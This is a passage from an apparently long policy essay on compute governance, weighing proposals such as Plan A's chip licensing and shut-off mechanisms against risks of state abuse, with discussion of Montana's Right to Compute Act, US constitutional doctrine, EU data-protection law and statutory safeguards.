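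But Kokotajlo's point doesn't show that the danger is the same under every policy. If governments abandoned the protections in Plan A, they would already have licensed data centers, network taps and a list of where nearly all the chips are, much of which they would have to build first under a looser policy. Whether Plan A is the better choice depends on how much power the winner of an unregulated race would have. Someone who expects that winner to command superintelligence by 2030 can reasonably accept the list of chips as the smaller danger. For someone who expects AI to progress gradually under several competing companies, the list would mostly add a risk.

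A participant who defended the plan replied to Thane that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control would be far better than one global dictator. 1a3orn doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China wouldn't agree to an arrangement in which the democracies could outvote it.

Public pressure could make the protections harder to drop. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo said one reason for publishing such a detailed plan was to give people a minimum standard for judging politicians' visions for AI. Voters who know the plan includes privacy and open research might notice if a government offers a version without them. Thane considers this possible in theory but is very pessimistic about it in practice.

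### Strong controls in a weakening democracy

thedavidsj's essay about draconian measures appeared before Plan A, so it isn't a reply to it, but its argument applies to any strict control of compute. Whoever runs such a system would be powerful for two reasons: the controls have to be severe, and the resource is important. thedavidsj thinks the danger is greatest during democratic backsliding, when elected leaders are already weakening the courts, the press or fair elections. A leader who controlled the supply of compute at that moment could use it to make his position permanent. The resulting society might be worse than no future at all, because it could combine vast suffering with a near-total loss of liberty.

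The essay responds to people who describe the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a short delay in the benefits of AI. If slowing down also creates a risk of permanent dictatorship, the delay is not its only downside. thedavidsj thinks draconian controls would probably add significantly more risk than they remove.

That judgment depends on numbers nobody knows well. Kokotajlo thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. If losing control would be a catastrophe, his figures imply that the plan removes at least 35 percentage points of risk, and the added risk of dictatorship would have to be very large to cancel that. For a reader who puts the risk of the current path at 5 percent, a 5 percent chance of permanent dictatorship would cancel the entire benefit,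 even if the plan made AI perfectly safe. A smaller chance would be enough if such a dictatorship were worse than extinction.

The argument also applies to some measures much more strongly than others, as thedavidsj accepts. A public list of large data centers wouldn't help a would-be dictator much, since he could compile one himself, but a remote switch already installed in every chip, or a license that officials can withdraw without giving reasons, would save him years.

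Plan A's designers can't choose which leaders would carry it out. In their scenario, the agreement begins around 2029, under whoever then governs the United States and China. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the designers' own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, each government would lose its outside check. The Chinese inspectors would go home, but the American government would keep its licensing office, records and legal powers.

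Waiting would reduce this danger. Buterin proposes that both sides of the debate should agree now on warning signs, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the bargain, because people have often crossed supposed red lines without much thought. A government eager for new powers might instead announce that a vague warning sign had already appeared, so measurable signs such as an unemployment rate would be safer.

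### What the US government did to AI companies in 2026

The AI Futures Project says Krier underestimates how much power the government already has over AI. According to its reply, the president can "hijack" a company under the Defense Production Act whenever he wants, or destroy its revenue by using export controls to block its models. Events in 2026 partly support this.

The clearest case was a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The company let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27 and threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers that might expose the military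 to sabotage by an adversary.

Anthropic didn't give in. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth chose the label, which also threatened the company's business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

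The threats were also hard to reconcile. The Defense Production Act is for obtaining things the country needs for its defense, while the label is for suppliers considered too dangerous to use. An official who threatens to use whichever law is available is using the laws as leverage, and a company can't protect itself from that by obeying the rules more carefully.

The government's temporary ban on Claude Fable is a less clear case. If the government's fear of misuse was well founded, the ban was a fairly ordinary safety measure, like pulling a drug from the market until the manufacturer fixes it, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it was. The AI Futures Project complains in a footnote to its reply that when the executive branch restricts a model today, the public can't see how it decided or whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors. Published research would help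 with that problem, which is a point in Plan A's favor.

A president cannot take over a company whenever he pleases. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its own orders first and direct scarce materials, and it is uncertain whether the Act also lets officials dictate how a company's AI may behave. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back. One critic in the discussion of the reply noted that using such powers drains a government's political capital and that it may lose in court. Those deterrents are a large part of what restrains the president now, so a new law that removed them would give him more power even if it allowed nothing he couldn't already attempt.

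Some compute rules could still add to the powers the government used in the two cases. The measures against Anthropic worked through federal purchasing and contractors, so the company could keep serving its other customers while it went to court. If it had needed a federal license for every data center it used, officials could have threatened all of its business at once, and it might have had to settle before a judge heard the case. A reporting duty wouldn't have given them that leverage, and a register adds little to the power of a government that can already pressure companies in other ways. But a government that has just used its powers against a critic is a poor candidate for discretion to license or shut off chips.

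### Who owns the chips now, and whom would licensing help?

Private companies hold most of the power over compute today. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the total computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified, up from 40 percent in 2019. About three quarters of that total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and a few other American companies probably own more than half of the world's AI compute.

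OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, depend on these owners and have rented most of their computing power from them. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. By Pettit's standard, this arrangement is a problem even if Google always behaves well.

Licensing could weaken these companies or protect them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps new competitors out, a problem now usually called regulatory capture. The simplest barrier is a fixed cost. If a license required $10 million a year in security and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 10 percent. The compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York reduce this problem because small developers fall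 below them.

Plan A is unlikely to be a scheme by the leading AI companies to protect themselves. They would have to publish their most valuable secrets, and the AI Futures Project expects the plan to cut their profits dramatically in the short run. Krier, who jokingly calls himself "an evil lab employee", works for a company that would lose from this, but his argument about the state doesn't depend on who employs him. One sympathetic participant in the discussion of the reply doubted that the plan's transparency would survive, because the companies have strong influence over governments and would probably obstruct, dodge or cheat.

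If they succeeded, companies might keep their secrets while governments still rationed the chips, and challengers would then face both barriers. Krier points out that algorithms have mattered less relative to compute since about 2018, so even full publication wouldn't help a newcomer that couldn't get enough chips. The allocation of permits may therefore matter more for competition than access to the research.

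A rule can easily favor large companies by accident, as Kokotajlo's suggestion for a purely American slowdown shows. He would have the leading developers spend 80 percent of their computing budget on customers and 20 percent on research and training. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could use 1 million for research and training. A challenger with 500,000 and no customers yet could use only 100,000, and would have to rent out the rest. Kokotajlo calls the idea tentative and would apply it only to leading companies, but a successful challenger would become subject to the rule just as it was catching up.

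Under Plan A, governments would cap the growth of computing power at about one doubling a year and let companies trade permits. Selling the permits would at least let newcomers bid on the same terms as established firms. The proceeds would fund a dividend for every citizen at a time when, in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo thinks this would spread economic power. Krier calls the proceeds "state-administered scarcity rents" because the government would earn them by keeping compute scarce.

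A dividend would give people money to spend, but it wouldn't replace the leverage they have when employers need their work and governments need their taxes. It would also be easy to change. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was allowed to. Alaskans could make up the difference from their wages, but most people in Plan A's 2036 wouldn't have wages.

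## Which legal limits and safeguards would restrain the state?

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to give people a legal right to own and use computing power. The law sets a demanding test for new restrictions, but it binds only Montana's state and local governments. Federal compute rules would have to satisfy the US Constitution, which protects private messages and published research much more strongly than business records or chips. Lawmakers could write further safeguards into a compute law. A determined government could remove most of them, but removing some would take time and happen in public.

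### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This closely resembles strict scrutiny, a test that American courts apply when a government discriminates by race or restricts speech because of its content, and that governments usually fail.

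The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that officials can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: risk policies for AI-run infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from knowingly distributed deepfakes, and action against nuisances such as a noisy data center. Preventing a catastrophe isn't among them, but the list is open-ended. The Act also defines computing resources broadly enough to include simple tools such as a slide rule.

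The Act also regulates AI in one respect. Anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, but they can write it after switching the system on. An earlier draft would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. Montana legislators dropped that requirement, but the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which urges Michigan to copy Montana, still describes it as part of the law.

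Supporters of the Act want the government to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that fraud and harassment stay illegal under the Act, while small firms gain some assurance that the state won't ban a new chip or model just for being powerful. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the Appleseed AI newsletter, adds that courts elsewhere will probably presume that legislators studied the issue before passing a law. This is true of ordinary economic regulation, which American courts uphold if they can think of any rational basis for it, but courts in every state already apply closer scrutiny to laws that restrict speech.

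The law covers more than Barkley suggests when he claims that it "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools", because a permit requirement or an administrative practice can also count as a restriction. His preference for punishing conduct also assumes that punishment can come in time, but after an engineered pandemic it would be too late.

Critics suspect the law's backers of acting out of self-interest. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), one critic says that big technology companies seem to be pushing these bills because they can't control what every local government does. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls it convenient that the bills are appearing during a race to build data centers. But a law can be good even if its backers are selfish, so critics would do better to challenge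 the comparison with free speech. Courts protect speech from majorities because majorities are tempted to silence people they dislike. It is less obvious that a data center's owner needs the same protection from voters who want the data center to be smaller.

The Act is also weaker than it looks. It expressly does not affect federal law, so it leaves chip export rules in place and wouldn't block Plan A. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it or exempt a new law from it. Legislators declared that the right follows from the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution, which would be much harder to change, but the constitution would protect the right only if the courts agreed.

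### Other states have been slow to follow

As of early October 2026, Montana still appears to be the only state with such a law, although ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, has been promoting one. ALEC likes that the test "flips the burden of proof" onto the government.

New Hampshire came closest. Its House passed a right-to-compute bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject in January, according to Bill Sponsor's *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6*. The amendment would have restrained later legislatures too, because they couldn't have repealed it by an ordinary vote.

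The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, so Ohio could still cap chip ownership by passing a statute. An Ohio House committee approved the bill in June 2026, but the full House hadn't passed it by August. The South Carolina General Assembly's version, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), was still in committee in March, two months before the legislature was due to adjourn.

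States have been much more eager to regulate AI than to limit its regulation. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1.

### Three measures under Montana's test

Suppose Montana required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Act applies to rules that restrict the "common or intended use" of computing resources, and a developer who has filed a report can keep training, so the Act might not apply. If it did, the state could argue that the rule affects few companies and that there is no less restrictive way to find out about large runs. Requiring every owner of a gaming card to file the same report would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

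A limit of eight H100s per person would probably fail Montana's test. It plainly restricts ownership, and eight of these chips running for a year perform only about a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP at which California's duties begin. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the limit by appealing to uncertainty, but the test requires the state to demonstrate that a restriction is necessary. The state might reply that owning a ninth chip is no longer lawful once a statute forbids it, but if a court accepted this, the right would no longer limit what statutes can forbid.

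A shut-off mechanism would stop lawful computing whenever officials used it. To satisfy the Act, Montana would need to limit the mechanism to very large clusters and specific dangers, and explain why a court order to the data center's owner wouldn't work just as well. A single state would find that hard to explain, because an owner in Montana can unplug the machines. The case for a remote switch depends mostly on distrust between countries, and such a switch would come from Congress or a treaty, neither of which the Act restrains.

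### Inspections and records under the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. A company can normally insist on a warrant before inspectors enter. The main exception covers "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the government had a substantial interest, surprise inspections were necessary, and the statute limited when, where and what the police could inspect.

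The Court later kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this down, five to four, because owners could not challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The majority wrote that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard.

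Those rulings are settled, but it is uncertain whether AI data centers could become a fifth such industry. In *Patel*, the majority stressed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. The government would argue that training superintelligence does, and a judge's decision might depend on which experts the judge believed. Congress could avoid the question by letting owners go to a judge before an inspection, as it did for chemical plants. That would rule out some surprise visits, although a large data center is hard to hide during the judge's review.

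Records held by other companies get less protection. The government can usually obtain bank records or lists of dialed phone numbers without a warrant, on the theory that the customer has voluntarily shared them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for cell phone location records. The FBI had obtained records of Timothy Carpenter's movements over 127 days from his phone companies, and the Court held, five to four, that this was a search and generally required a warrant.

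A bill for 10,000 rented H100s looks much more like a bank record than a record of someone's movements, but the text of a person's chatbot conversations looks more like private letters. In 2010 a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider. Extending that reasoning to chatbots seems natural, but judges may not do so. *Carpenter* also left open how its rule applies to collection for foreign affairs or national security, which is how a government would describe monitoring under a treaty with China. Foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment, even if their requests run through an American data center.

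It is less clear whether officials could make companies build monitoring into their chips. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so the legal question was never resolved. But the FBI was relying on a general law from 1789, and Congress can pass more specific ones. Since 1994, it has required phone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can wiretap calls.

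Bernabei and colleagues recommend that chips report only limited information, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether a training run has passed a threshold. The threshold check seems modest, but a database of snapshots would be an obvious target for spies because weights are usually an AI company's most valuable secret. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

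A shut-off order would also have to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. Officials can sometimes act before a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court let federal inspectors halt a dangerous mine immediately, since the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. A domestic shut-off with the same arrangement might satisfy due process. If Beijing controlled the switch, however, the chips' owner would get no hearing. The Constitution would still bind the US government after it signed a treaty, but American courts couldn't make China turn the chips back on.

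### Is training a model a form of speech?

Courts treat limits on publishing very differently from limits on computing. An order that forbids publication in advance is almost always unconstitutional. In 1971, the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. A trial court did block *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the order lasted only a few months.

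Computer code falls somewhere in between. Two federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that code is speech, as the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion had. The 2001 court still upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what a program does more freely than what it expresses.

Lawyers who consider training a form of speech can cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision that treated creating information as speech. Others see training as an industrial process and argue that running 100,000 chips for a month expresses nothing. A court that agreed with them might still apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict conduct for an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas. A cap on large training runs would have a fair chance of surviving that standard. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a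 law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to Congress's judgment about national security.

The First Amendment can limit how the government regulates equipment. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink used by newspapers and exempted the first $100,000 a year, so only a handful of large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 because the power to single out a few publishers could be used to punish them. A general cap on AI chips is different because most of the chips do work unrelated to publishing. A license that officials could refuse to companies whose chatbots criticized the president would be much closer to Minnesota's tax.

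MIRI's proposed research ban would face the most serious constitutional objection because it restricts research based on its content and would apply to unclassified work. Its defenders could cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on giving expert training to foreign terrorist groups, even training in peaceful negotiation. But the justices emphasized that people could still speak independently, whereas the MIRI draft would stop independent scientists from sharing certain results. As for experiments themselves, governments already restrict dangerous work with pathogens, and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether the Constitution separately protects running an experiment. A court might therefore let Congress ban some AI training experiments but still protect a paper that explains the mathematics.

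### Proportionality and data protection in Europe

European courts rely less on categories such as "speech" or "closely regulated". Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits a right must serve a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it and go no further than necessary. Its burden must also be proportionate to its benefit. The Charter protects privacy, personal data, scientific research and the freedom to run a business, so nearly any compute rule would have to pass this test. The Court of Justice has often let governments restrict businesses in the public interest, but it has been much stricter about surveillance.

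The Court's closest precedents concern stored data. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records didn't include the contents of the communications, but nearly all the people they covered were suspected of nothing. In 2020 the Court allowed general storage for a limited time if a country faces a serious threat to national security, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. A rule that made AI companies keep all their users' requests for inspectors would probably be harder to justify than the 2014 law, because the requests are the contents. It is unclear how differently the Court would treat storing them as evidence for later checks.

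A public register of chip owners could also be unlawful. In 2022 the Court invalidated a rule that let anyone look up the individuals who ultimately own a company, because public access went further than fighting money laundering required. Regulators and banks could still see the data. A public list of companies' data centers would raise little difficulty, but one that gave the home addresses of hobbyists with nine H100s would probably be unlawful.

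The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect personal data for a stated purpose, keep no more than they need and delete it afterward. It protects people, not companies, so it would cover chatbot users much better than cloud providers. Governments can legislate exceptions for security, but these must again be necessary and proportionate. European law offers no absolute protection either, but officials have to justify how much data they take even when the purpose is legitimate.

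### Safeguards lawmakers could add

Constitutional limits apply even if lawmakers don't consider them. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments also build safeguards into the rules, in statutes where possible. The first five rows of the table cover their principles, and the other four cover measures common in surveillance or arms control law. Sastry and colleagues count judicial review and public reports as procedural protections, but the table lists them separately because they can fail in different ways.

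| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | What it depends on | Could a determined government remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | Searching or prosecuting ordinary owners | A clear limit in the statute | Yes, by changing a definition |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Reading users' requests | Finished equipment that outsiders can test | Yes, in data centers on its own soil |
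| Only risks that need action in advance | Turning chip rules against disfavored businesses | A short list of risks | Yes, by adding to the list |
| Regular review | Keeping rules after the reason has gone | Reviewers willing to loosen them | Easily, by reviewing on paper only |
| Public comment, inspectors general, whistleblower protection | Arbitrary or hidden decisions | Officials who can't be fired for objecting | Largely, through dismissals and emergency exceptions |
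| Sunset clause | Making emergency powers permanent | A legislature willing to let them lapse | Only with the votes to renew |
| Judicial review | Punishing critics | People knowing what was done to them, and officials obeying judges | With difficulty while courts stay independent |
| Published statistics | Expanding a program quietly | Honest counting | Yes, by classifying or redefining the numbers |
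| Control shared between several bodies | One official acting alone | Bodies that answer to different people | Yes, if it can replace their heads |

Regulators lose little today by excluding small machines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centers. But the exemption leaves gaps. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single chip and $200. Biden's executive order addressed part of this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. A narrow rule like that covers some dangerous small models without affecting other small developers, but each new exception makes the exemption less reliable.

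Regular review has a deeper conflict with enforcement, because reviewers have reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, to spare small companies, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, to keep catching dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would stop covering models with that capability in about a year. If reviewers raised the threshold to 10^27 to spare startups, it would stop covering them immediately. Sastry and colleagues want a review at least every year, but reviewers would still have to decide whether it is worse to burden small companies or to miss dangerous models.

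Limiting the rules to catastrophic risks would prevent something like Louisiana's use of drug schedules against abortion pills, at least until legislators changed the list. It would also stop officials from using chip controls against ordinary fraud, which other laws can punish afterward. But "catastrophic" could be interpreted broadly. A government that wanted to control political chatbots could claim that they threaten national security, and a court might hesitate to contradict it.

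Sunset clauses have a mixed record in surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and often picks up Americans' messages too. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must help. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and Lennett, describes another push to reauthorize it that month. But in 2020 Congress let a different power lapse, one the government had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A sunset clause forces a vote on whether to keep a power, but doesn't guarantee that the power will end. In a treaty on AI, it would also give both countries a date to prepare for, perhaps by stockpiling chips.

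The same phone records program shows how secrecy can defeat judicial review. A special court that heard only the government's side approved the program for years. After Edward Snowden's leak made it public in 2013, an appeals court heard from the other side and ruled in 2015 that the program was illegal. In a separate 2013 case, the Supreme Court turned away people challenging Section 702 because they couldn't prove the government was monitoring them. A compute law would therefore need to make officials notify the people they inspect or cut off, after a delay if necessary. Requiring a judge's approval before every action could let a dangerous training run finish, but a judge could review an emergency order within days.

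Published numbers help restrain the state when someone can act on them. The FBI's searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from nearly 3 million in a year to under 60,000 two years later, after the bureau changed its search system and while Congress was debating renewal. It's unclear from the numbers which of these caused the drop. Figures on compute inspections would be similarly useful, but details of which clusters inspectors had missed would help anyone planning to hide one.

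Requiring several bodies to agree can have opposite effects, depending on whether they must approve a training run or a shutdown. If five bodies must all approve a training run, any one of them can block it. Sastry and colleagues warn that this would give enormous power to every party with a veto. If all five must approve a shutdown, a single corrupt body can't force one, but any body can block a shutdown that is justified. Suppose each body would approve an abusive shutdown with a probability of 10 percent and a justified one with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. Requiring all five to agree would prevent almost all abusive shutdowns, but would also block 41 percent of justified ones. Requiring only three of the five would allow slightly under 1 percent of abusive shutdowns and block the same share of justified ones.

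The bodies' decisions wouldn't be independent if one president could dismiss all their heads. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court. He also fired more than a dozen inspectors general that year, and a judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Giving some of the keys to Congress, the courts or state governments would make it harder for a president to gain control of them all, though the US Constitution might not allow all of those arrangements.
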